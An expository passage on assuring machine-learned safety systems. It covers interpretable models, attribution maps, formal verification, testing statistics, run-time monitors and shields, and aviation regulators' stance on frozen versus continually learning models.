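Each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a map for a pair of features. With 46 features and 10 pairs, a doctor has 56 graphs to read. The model ranked a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor 85.8% of the time, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression. The neural networks of the 1990s had outperformed logistic regression by about two points on the same data, so the readable model was only slightly less accurate than they were, if at all.

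The model adds the contributions together, so an expert can edit one without changing the others. Suppose a patient's log-odds are −2.2 before the asthma term, a risk of 10%. If the learned term is −0.3, the risk falls to 7.6%. Deleting the term returns the risk to 10%, and changing it to +0.3 raises the risk to 13%. The correct value has to come from medical judgement, because the records include too few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

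The graphs also showed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk as well, probably because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because normal or missing values were recorded as zero, which left no measurements between 40 and 120 beats per minute.

Caruana and colleagues warn that the graphs in a readable model still describe correlations, which may not be causal, and that some graphs would change if engineers added or removed features and retrained the model. For example, if engineers removed asthma from the data and retrained, a related feature such as wheezing could take over part of its misleading effect. Deleting the asthma term from the finished model avoids this.

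Whether a pattern is an error also depends on the model's purpose, so a reviewer can spot the error only by knowing that purpose. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) considers the same model good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many asthma patients die under the usual care, P(death | asthma), whereas a doctor deciding on admission needs to know the risk of death if the patient is sent home, P(death | asthma, do(send home)).

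Models become harder to read as they grow. A second model, which predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed the six most important terms for each of three patients rather than trying to examine them all. The features at least had names, which can help a reader spot a suspicious one. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) describes a model of deaths in intensive care that used a priest's visit as a strong sign of imminent death, which anyone reading a list of its important inputs would notice. A camera image has no comparable list, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning.

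### Rules extracted from a neural controller

Engineers can also try to describe a network with rules fitted to its behaviour. Müller, Böcking and Färber (2022), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning by Identifying Comprehensible Constraints in Expert Demonstrations*, did this for neural controllers in simulated tasks:

1. Run the trained controller and record 15,000 time steps of states and actions.
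2. Fit a decision tree, which predicts the action by asking a series of yes/no questions about the state.
3. Turn each path through the tree into a rule, such as "if the pole leans right and is falling, push right".
4. Keep the rules that apply to more than 0.5% of the recorded states and match the controller's action in more than 95% of those states.

They then let the rules override a program that chose its actions at random. On a pole-balancing task with a maximum score of 500, the random program alone scored between 8 and 95. With the full, unfiltered set of rules, it matched the original controller in some runs but dropped to 167 in others. The rules also helped in a simulated moon landing, though less reliably. They did not improve performance in a walking task, which the original controller had not mastered either.

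In the landing task, the original controller headed for the landing pad even from far away. The rules reproduced this dangerous behaviour by forcing the random program into the same manoeuvre, which ended in crashes. An engineer might notice such a rule by reading it, but the agreement figure would not reveal the danger, because the rule described the controller accurately.

The 95% threshold is also less strict than it sounds. At ten commands a second, 5% disagreement means one different command every two seconds on average. Many of these differences may be harmless, but they could cluster in rare situations where the right command matters most. Müller and colleagues measured agreement on the same recordings they used to fit the tree, so agreement may be lower in states the controller has not yet encountered.

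If engineers install the rules, they have read what will run, and any gap between the rules and the network shows up as lower performance. If they install the network and use the rules only as evidence for approval, nobody has examined how the network behaves where it departs from the rules. Suppose a forklift's network follows only the floor marking, which agrees with the obstacle's shape in 97% of images. Engineers who gave the tree only the features they considered relevant, such as the shape, would obtain the rule "stop if there is an obstacle-like shape". The rule would pass the threshold and look sensible, even though the network ignores the shape.

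### Attribution maps

For images, engineers often display attribution results as a map of the important regions. One simple method measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. The National Academies consider such explanations important for finding shortcuts. A map is useful for approval only if it helps reviewers notice a misleading cue they did not already suspect.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers relied on a planted cue, and only some participants were told about possible misleading cues. The table gives the median ratings.

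| What participants saw | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts, such as stripes | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The maps had some effect, since the faulty model's median rating was 3 with them and 4 without. But a 3 means undecided, and an approval process needs someone to reject the faulty model. The only group that rejected it saw the concept scores and already knew about the possible cues.

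Maps can also highlight a cue that the model does not use. Adebayo and colleagues compared each map for an image containing a hospital-style tag with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For classifiers of hand X-rays, the four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 with models that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 with models that did not. For classifiers of dog breeds, the scores hardly differed between the two kinds of model, at 0.71 to 0.88 with models that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 with models that did not. When the planted cue was a blurred background, the maps could not reliably reveal it.

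*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more favourably that some explanations may be effective even when nobody knows the cue. The two positions are compatible, because a computer comparing the explanations of sound and faulty models may find a consistent difference that a person looking at a few maps would miss.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) raise a larger doubt in *Feature salience*. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same photographs. A translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats in the first version, on half of each in the second, and on none in the third. The watermark could help tell the animals apart only in the first version.

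Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3%. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all. One of the methods, with the same settings, had revealed the horse classifier's reliance on a source tag, so a highlighted tag is weaker evidence of such reliance than it seemed at the time.

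The maps may have been right that the watermarks affected the networks' calculations, since a network may have to process a watermark to detect the animal beneath it. But they did not show whether the network used the watermark as evidence of a dog, which is what a reviewer wants to know. Testing the networks on images with a different arrangement of watermarks did show this. Networks trained on the misleading version ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar images, but only 79% of the time when the watermarks were evenly distributed. Networks trained on the evenly distributed version scored about 89% on every test set.

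Developers can even train a model to produce reassuring attribution maps. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) studied training methods that penalise a network when its map highlights anything other than the object. These methods raised the share of the attribution that fell on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy on images with randomly assigned cues by at most 1.6 points. Training on images of the object alone raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points. A reviewer who compared only the maps could therefore choose a model that is less accurate when the cues are random.

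*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines the saliency maps of many images into a table showing how much each kind of region, such as sky or road, contributes to the model's classifications. This exposed shortcuts that affected only a small fraction of images, which a reviewer could easily miss by sampling a few maps. But the table can't be more reliable than the maps it combines.

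The way a tool presents its explanations also influences reviewers. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), non-experts used five explanation tools on biased models, and those who understood a model better trusted it less. But changes to the display that made the bias less noticeable raised trust without improving the model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) tested whether additional material, such as accuracy statistics, could persuade people that a biased model was fair, and concluded that such material won the model unjustified support. That experiment had only 83 participants, and neither study involved safety engineers.

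### Proving properties of a network

Formal verification can prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a specified range, including untested ones. Its best-known application is to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. An early prototype used 45 neural networks, each with eight layers and 300 hidden nodes. The networks take the speeds and courses of two aircraft and output an advisory to turn, or to continue if there is no conflict.

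In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved several properties of these networks. For example, a network always reports no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never does so if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. They also proved that, for certain inputs, small changes leave the advice unchanged.

To prove such a property, a program searches for a counterexample, an input within the stated range that leads to a forbidden output. If it shows that none exists, the property holds. A small braking network illustrates the search. Let d be the distance to an obstacle in metres, and let the car brake whenever this score is positive:

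score = max(0, 45 − d) − 2·max(0, 25 − d)

The property is that the car brakes at every distance from 0 to 35 metres. Each max(0, …) is a node that is either active or outputs zero, and within each combination of these states the score is a straight line. Only two combinations are possible here:

- From 25 to 35 metres, only the first node is active and the score is 45 − d. Its lowest value is 10, so the car always brakes.
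- Below 25 metres, both nodes are active and the score is d − 5. At 3 metres it is −2, so the car does not brake.

Tests at 10, 20 and 30 metres would all have passed. If retraining changes the 2 to 1.5, the score below 25 metres is 7.5 + 0.5d, which is always positive, and this proves the property.

With 300 such nodes, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to check one at a time. The solver built by Katz and colleagues avoids checking most of them. It starts with a trial assignment of values that may violate some of the network's equations, then repairs the violations one by one. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when the repairs fail to settle a node. Katz and colleagues report that the search can often ignore many of the nodes. The problem is still NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

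These networks were about ten times as large as any that earlier tools had verified, but they are much smaller than the image networks in cars, which have millions of parameters or more. Researchers compare newer tools in a yearly competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main criteria were still speed and the size of network a tool can handle. The National Academies conclude that formal methods do not scale to large networks, so engineers have to rely on testing.

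Even with faster solvers, engineers would still face the problem of stating the right property. ACAS Xu takes physical quantities as inputs, so they can write "close and on a collision course" as a set of inequalities. A camera supplies only pixel values, and the National Academies point out that nobody knows how to specify in those terms that an image contains a car. Engineers can specify that no pixel changes by more than a small amount, but painting hatching on a floor changes many pixels by much more.

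"Relies on the right cause" is harder still. For the forklift detector with two cues, engineers could require that

f(s, +1) = f(s, −1) for every value of s,

which says that the marking m never changes the decision. A solver would refute this at once for the detector trained in the first warehouse. But the requirement names the marking, and a network that met it could still rely on a lamp or a shadow. To state that a network uses no misleading cue, engineers would need a complete list of the inputs that should matter and of how the world produces them. If they had such a list for camera images, they might not need to learn the detector from data.

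A proof also does not show that the inputs are accurate. If a faulty sensor reports a nearby aircraft as distant, the network will report no conflict, as the proved property requires.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose a system fails in each trial with probability p, independently of the other trials. The probability that it passes N trials in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

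p ≈ −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

After N successes in a row, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/N, because a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

If a detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 test images, engineers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At ten images a second, that rate would still allow about 11 errors an hour. For the most serious failures in airliners, engineers commonly aim for a rate below one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing, with the same confidence, would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need 340 years, and a single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours.

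Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, cite two 1993 papers that showed testing alone cannot provide this level of assurance. They conclude that engineers need either some knowledge of how the AI works inside or a system whose safety does not depend on the AI. They also mention statistical techniques that somewhat reduce the amount of testing.

Retraining can change every weight in a network, so the old version's failure-free hours are weak evidence about the new one. In a conventional program, an engineer can often argue that a change to one part leaves the others unaffected. The FAA notes that the need to assure each version limits how often developers can release updates.

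The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the conditions of use, and a spurious correlation is most dangerous where the two differ. Suppose a braking model fails whenever the road is icy under a clear sky, and only one in ten million test hours has those conditions. The model will probably complete three million hours without a failure, which would appear to support a failure rate below one in a million hours. If the manufacturer sells the car in a region where one hour in a hundred is clear and icy, the failure rate there is one in a hundred hours.

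The National Academies suggest dividing the conditions of use into scenarios, such as merging onto a motorway in rain, and testing each one separately so that results from rare conditions aren't hidden in an average. Because the 3/N rule applies to each scenario, supporting an error rate below 1 in 10,000 in each of 100 scenarios takes 30,000 error-free trials per scenario, or three million in all. The Academies also want a separate team to specify and collect the test data. This should help reveal spurious correlations, because a second team that visits different warehouses or uses different cameras may not reproduce a correlation that the first team recorded by accident.

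Even careful engineers cannot be certain that test cases represent future ones. For example, the National Academies note that a novelty detector's measured error rate holds only if the unfamiliar objects in the test represent those it will encounter in use.

### Changing one cue at a time

If engineers suspect a particular cue, they can test it with far fewer trials by changing it and leaving everything else the same. The "spurious score" that Adebayo and colleagues used to sort their models works this way:

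1. Choose images that lack the cue and that the model does not assign to the class associated with it.
2. Add the cue to each image.
3. Count the share of images that the model now assigns to that class.

A model counted as faulty if the score exceeded 0.85 and as sound if it stayed below 0.1 for every cue tested. For the forklift, engineers would paint hatching into images of unmarked floor that the detector classifies as clear. The detector from the first warehouse would report an obstacle in all of them, a score of 1, although it passed 95% of the held-out test. A detector that used only the shape would score 0. If the detector's output did not change for any of 3,000 edited images, the 3/N rule would put the rate of such errors below 0.1% for similar images.

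This method changes the model's input, so it shows what the model responds to without anyone having to interpret a map. It also works for models too large to read or verify.

Dembinsky and colleagues use a related test that completely separates the object from the cue. They measure a model's accuracy on images that show only the object, then subtract its accuracy on images that show only the cue. With ten classes, a model that ignores the cue should score about 10% on the cue-only images. A much higher score reveals the shortcut, even if the model also recognises the object well.

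The edit itself can mislead engineers, because painted hatching may have sharper edges than real hatching and a model might respond to those edges. Engineers can check for this by adding an irrelevant pattern in the same way, or by photographing the same floor before and after someone applies real tape.

Engineers also have to know what the correct response is. If they changed the asthma entry in a patient's record and the predicted risk fell, the test would not show whether the fall was an error. To judge that, they would have to know about intensive care. For a controller, they also have to run the test in a simulator or on a track, because feedback can amplify a small change in one command.

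The main limitation of testing a cue with an edit is that someone has to suggest the cue first. Reviewers can get suggestions from attribution maps, readable models, incident reports and people who know the site, then use an edit to confirm or reject each one. An attribution map that often makes wrong suggestions is still useful, because each one only adds another test. The National Academies also recommend randomly altering inputs that are supposed to be irrelevant, which can reveal some cues that nobody had suggested.

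Changing one cue at a time can miss a shortcut that depends on several cues. Suppose a detector triggers a stop when at least two of three things are visible: hatching, a warning lamp and a strip of tape. If the three always appear together in the warehouse, every image contains either all of them or none. Removing one from an image with all three leaves two, and adding one to an image with none leaves only one, so the decision never changes and the detector passes every single-cue test. Engineers could test combinations instead, but testing every combination of 20 suspected cues would require about a million versions of each image.

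## Limits placed around a learned controller in operation

Tests before approval cannot cover every combination of cues. Engineers may therefore also limit what a learned controller can do in operation by installing a run-time monitor, a separate program that checks the controller's actions and can override them. The check does not depend on how the controller arrived at an action, so the monitor can stop a dangerous one even if nobody has discovered the shortcut behind it.

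The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. A capable controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system, and a simple, verified backup controller takes over when a monitor predicts danger. Engineers call this and similar designs run-time assurance. ASTM F3269, a standard for uncrewed aircraft, describes a run-time assurance architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers can change the main controller without verifying the monitor and backup again. It adds that run-time assurance should increase confidence in a controller that already deserves some, not replace that confidence.

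The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### One cycle of the monitor

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared, after a delay of half a second. Stopping therefore takes

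20 × 0.5 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres,

and the monitor has to act before the gap falls to 50 metres. If the controller makes ten decisions a second, the car covers 2 metres between decisions, so the monitor must look one cycle ahead:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as holding the speed at 20 metres per second.
2. The monitor predicts the gap and speed at the next decision if that action goes ahead, and calculates the distance the car would then need to stop.
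3. If the predicted gap is at least that long, the monitor passes the action on. At a gap of 53 metres, the prediction is 51, so the car carries on.
4. Otherwise, the backup controller brakes. At 51 metres, the prediction is 49, so the monitor replaces the action now and the car stops with a metre to spare.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that break no rule from states that are safe. A car 45 metres from the obstacle at this speed has not hit anything, but the backup can no longer prevent a collision.

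The monitor also needs a rule for returning control. Once the car slows a little, its stopping distance is again shorter than the gap, so a monitor that returned control immediately could alternate between full braking and driving on. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by keeping control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

Engineers may be unable to write an aircraft's safe states as a formula. Instead, the monitor can simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state in every cycle, and check that it breaks no limit and ends in a known safe state, such as flying in a level circle. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise and to errors in the model.

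### Changing an action gradually

A monitor can also alter an action slightly instead of replacing it. One method uses a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the set of safe states and zero at its edge. The monitor allows only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + γh ≥ 0

where γ is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall quickly while it is large but only slowly when it is small, so h never drops below zero.

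For the car, let v be the speed and d the gap at the moment when the command takes effect, and let u be the commanded acceleration, which is negative for braking. The car is safe if h = d − v²/10 is not negative. Since d shrinks at the rate v, the condition becomes

u ≤ 5(γh/v − 1)

The table uses γ = 1 per second and assumes that the car holds 20 metres per second during the delay.

| Gap when the controller decides, in metres | h, in metres | Highest acceleration allowed, in metres per second squared |
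|---|---|---|
| 90 | 40 | 5 |
| 70 | 20 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | −2.5 |
| 50 | 0 | −5 |

The monitor selects the allowed action closest to the proposed one. At 60 metres, it would increase proposed braking from 1 to 2.5 but leave proposed braking of 3 unchanged. A larger γ would make it intervene later and more abruptly.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report flights with a related filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. The filter continually simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, to calculate h. It then mixes the two commands:

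command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

Here β is a positive constant, and λ is almost zero far from a limit and 1 at the limit. In September 2024, a human pilot flew 14 tests, trying to break the limits that the filter had to enforce. Each test involved one or more of three kinds of limit: an altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, a boundary on the map, and a load between 0.2 and 4 g.

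The aircraft stayed within the altitude limits and the boundary. The load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the filter capped the commanded load and the aircraft's real response was more complicated than the model. When the pilot pushed against the altitude floor, the aircraft bounced gently, and the filter began to intervene rather far above it.

Fourteen successes alone are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 19%, so confidence in the filter must come mainly from the mathematics, which assumes that the model is accurate enough. The flights also did not test a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested one, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of the same aircraft. After tuning, the filter kept the aircraft within its limits.

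### Shields for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, engineers often call the monitor a shield. It can protect the system during training as well as afterwards, when the learner would otherwise discover dangerous actions by trying them. The method in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a model of the environment, calculates the risk of each action in each state, and blocks those above a threshold δ:

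allowed actions in state s = {a : risk(s, a) ≤ δ}

In a simulated grid with slippery tiles and lava, shielded learners with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 rarely fell into the lava. An unshielded learner also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling in throughout training.

Shields have also worked on real robots. In *CarryOn* (2026), a robot arm had learned to move a carrot with no obstacles present. When the experimenters put an obstacle in its way, the arm completed none of 20 trials without touching the obstacle. With a shield that checked the geometry of each movement, it completed all 20.

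The simulated results in *CarryOn* were less favorable. For a controller that had already had extra safety training, the shield reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 52.6% to 6.1%. But the share in which the robot finished its task without a violation rose only from 25.3% to 25.6%. Most of the runs that the shield made safe therefore ended with the task unfinished, because the shield blocks wrong movements without supplying the right ones.

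### When the monitor relies on the same perception

All these calculations depend on the obstacle's position. Suppose the car's learned detector reports a gap of 80 metres when the true gap is 45. The controller proposes to drive on, and the monitor allows it after calculating that 78 metres will remain at the next decision. The forklift that relies on floor markings has a worse problem, because it reports a pallet on bare floor as clear floor and so its monitor has no gap to compare with the stopping distance.

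A successful test of a filter may not cover this fault. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a drone flew among obstacles three times without colliding, but an external motion-capture system measured its position and movement 240 times a second. A drone outdoors would have to estimate both from its own sensors.

Engineers can give the monitor a separate way of detecting obstacles. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A geometric program separates points on the ground from points on obstacles by the slope between neighbouring measurements. The program is not trained on data, so it cannot learn a shortcut, and it does not need to classify an obstacle as a truck or a pedestrian. If the program finds an obstacle that the learned detector has missed, and the car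 might not be able to stop before hitting it, the monitor brakes.

Because engineers can analyse the geometry, they can calculate the distance D within which the program must detect an obstacle of a given height, less a safety margin. With braking a and delay L, this sets a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For the example car, D = 50 metres gives a maximum speed of 20 metres per second, as expected. If the program could guarantee detection only within 21 metres, the car would have to stay under about 12 metres per second (44 km/h). Bansal and colleagues' simulated car had stronger brakes and almost no delay, so a similar detection distance allowed 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h).

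In simulation, obstacles were deleted from the learned detector's output. Below the speed limit, the car avoided collisions as often as an ideal car that braked from the first moment. Above the limit, it crashed more often than the ideal car.

Bansal and colleagues also ran the geometric program on recordings of 16 real driving scenes in clear weather, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison flagged 163 as missed. They inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to faulty labels. In the other ten, they found that the program had split a vehicle into parts, so they counted no real misses. This is encouraging, but the labels often cover the same vehicle in successive frames, so the number of independent tests is much smaller than 7,565. The guarantee covers only stationary obstacles, and the analysis leaves out the steps that filter noise and draw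 the obstacles' outlines.

A second sensor helps most if it fails at different times from the first. Suppose the learned detector and the lidar program each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both miss the same obstacle in 1 case in 1,000,000. But if 1 obstacle in 10,000 stands in fog too thick for either to detect it, both miss at least that many, which is a hundred times the rate for independent errors.

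If the monitor has to use learned perception, engineers can make it allow for errors. The shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) works with a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway from camera images. The method turns each estimate into a set of possible positions that includes the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits an action only if it is acceptable for all of them. Under the same rule, a car that must brake when the gap ahead is less than 50 metres would brake if the gap could be anywhere from 45 to 60 metres. However, engineers use test images to determine how large the sets must be. If a floor marking was a reliable cue in those images, the sets can be too small in a warehouse where it is not.

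### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

A detector can add further protection by recognising when the system has left the conditions it was designed for. The National Academies give the example of a car that may drive itself only on motorways, by day and in good weather. A detector could check the car's location by satellite and use a camera to judge the light and look for fog or rain. But if a learned model interprets the camera image, the model's errors become the detector's errors too. Novelty detectors have a similar weakness, because they miss differences that their networks do not represent.

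To train a detector of operating conditions, the Academies suggest collecting examples of all the ways in which the system could leave its permitted conditions. Engineers then choose a threshold that catches nearly all departures without too many false alarms. This is difficult when departures are rare. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 checks take place outside the permitted conditions. The two thresholds in this made-up example give:

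| Threshold | Departures caught | Departures missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: catches 99%, with false alarms in 1% of normal checks | 99 | 1 | 999 |
| Less sensitive: catches 80%, with false alarms in 0.1% of normal checks | 80 | 20 | about 100 |

With the sensitive threshold, about nine alarms in ten are false. The figures in both rows also hold only if the test examples resemble the departures that will occur in operation. A detector trained to recognise rain, fog and darkness could accept images from a clear, freezing morning, when the road is icy but the image looks normal. A road-surface thermometer would be more useful there than a better camera model.

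An alarm can trigger a milder response than an emergency stop. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the Academies recommend slowing down and approaching it to get a better view. Halving the example car's speed to 10 metres per second cuts its stopping distance from 50 metres to 15, so it can safely get much closer before deciding.

### The cost of needless takeovers

A needless takeover can cause an accident, for example when a car brakes hard in front of another. It can also lead people to disable the monitor. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a pilot in a study of Auto GCAS thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots switch the system off. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions".

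To define interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Hobbs and colleagues note that lift doors call for the opposite choice, reopening even when they may not need to, because an unnecessary reopening does little harm and a door that closes on a person can injure them.

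An overly cautious shield can prevent the learned controller from ever acting. In one test in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), the shield kept a simulated one-legged robot safe, but only by overriding the learned controller with the backup controller at every step. The paper attributes such results to the quality of the backup controller and the small set of states from which engineers had verified that it could recover.

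### Around a controller that keeps learning

A fixed monitor can limit a self-updating controller without anyone having to approve each new version. Winther and Fredriksen describe two ways to add such a controller to an existing plant.

In the better case, the plant already has an independent safety function, such as the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The learned controller runs the process, and a monitor returns control to the old controller if the process starts to go wrong. If this does not prevent a problem, the safety function still acts. The learned controller's mistakes then mostly cause interruptions, provided engineers show that the new equipment cannot interfere with the safety function.

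In the other case, the old controller was itself responsible for safety. Engineers then have to show three things:

- The monitor detects trouble and hands over control before the process becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can keep the process safe from that point.
- Neither the learning controller nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

Whether there is time to switch controllers depends on how fast the process changes. A large tank that takes an hour to overheat leaves plenty of time, but a car at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres in half a second.

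The monitor's interventions also affect what the controller learns. Suppose the controller proposes to accelerate towards an obstacle and the backup brakes instead. If the training program records the proposed action with the result, the data will show acceleration followed by a safe stop. The controller could learn that accelerating near obstacles is harmless, and would then depend entirely on the monitor. Engineers can avoid this false link by recording the action the car actually took, and can penalise takeovers so that the controller learns to avoid them. A fixed monitor enforces only the limits that engineers gave it, so a rule against collisions would not prevent a controller from learning to stop for every shadow.

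### When the process changes

The guarantees apply to the monitor's model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues point out that they no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from that model. On the slippery road from the first braking example, the car needs 60 metres to stop, but the monitor still does not intervene until the gap is close to 50 metres. After the half-second delay, 40 metres remain, and the car hits the obstacle at about 9 metres per second (32 km/h). The learned controller may have adapted perfectly to the road, but if it makes a mistake there, the monitor intervenes too late.

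Engineers can instead design the monitor for the worst case. If it is set for braking of 2 metres per second squared, as on ice, it acts at 110 metres, which would cause needless braking on every dry road. Engineers can also let the monitor measure road grip and update its own model, but then part of the safety function learns in service and needs the same assurance and excitation as any other self-updating model.

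Updating the monitor can work well in simulations. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a shield that learned its model of the environment while the controller was training. In most environments, it allowed about as many safety violations as a shield that had the correct model from the start. The shield still depended on experience that the learner had to gather first, and in a car, gathering it could involve collisions.

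A more cautious approach is to update the shield only after checking the change on separate data. The method in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to propose a new set of safe states and another to certify it, and keeps the old set if certification fails. This makes the shield less likely to accept a set that fits the first batch by chance. But if the road freezes after the car has collected both batches, the check can't detect the change because both batches describe the dry road.

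## Official rules on models that are frozen or keep learning

When engineers change a learned model or the monitor around it, someone has to assess the change and decide whether the new version needs fresh approval. Regulators broadly agree on this for frozen models, but they disagree about models that keep learning. The European aviation regulator wants to exclude them for now, the US medical regulator accepts changes that it has reviewed in advance, and European product law allows learning that stays within set limits.

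### Aviation

In the United States, the designer of a frozen model must show, as for any other aircraft system, that it performs its intended function and that its failures are acceptably rare or harmless. The FAA also expects the designer to consider the conditions in which the model will operate throughout the product's life. The FAA has no general method yet for judging the evidence, so it agrees on criteria with each applicant in a project-specific "issue paper". It wants companies to begin with functions whose failure would have only minor effects.

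Self-updating models are a lower priority for the FAA. It warns that they could perform worse as they adapt, and that they might need new regulations, active monitoring or repeated certification. In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA expected research on them to stay at the earliest stage for more than three years, while methods for the most critical frozen models might be ready in three to five years. The FAA planned to update the roadmap periodically, but Version I still seems to be current in late 2026.

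Two US research reports suggest that frozen models are also a problem, at least for critical functions. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a safety argument for a learned system that aligns an aircraft with the runway. "DAL A" is the design assurance level for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

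EASA has gone further and drafted rules, which it published in November 2025 as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. It presents them as aviation's response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reports that the draft covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA therefore does not share the FIA's preference for supervised learning in cars.

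EASA is much stricter about learning in service. It told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that, at this stage, it does not permit "continuous or online learning during operations" in certified environments. Developers have to train offline and install new versions through a controlled and documented process. Organisations also have to define performance indicators, watch for deviations and keep records that investigators can trace.

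A frozen model can still fall outside the draft. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary on a website for drone pilots, lists both online learning and systems whose failure could be catastrophic as exclusions. A learned flight controller for an airliner would therefore probably be excluded, however its engineers had trained it. The draft covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision, but not advanced automation. EASA also wants to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas", according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025).

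The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety functions if nobody can understand or track how they turn inputs into decisions. Taken literally, that would rule out most deep neural networks, including frozen ones.

None of this is binding yet. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal, planned for 2026 but not yet published at that point, will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft of its next guidance paper, which covers reinforcement learning and advanced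 automation, for comment until 12 August.

### Approving medical changes in advance

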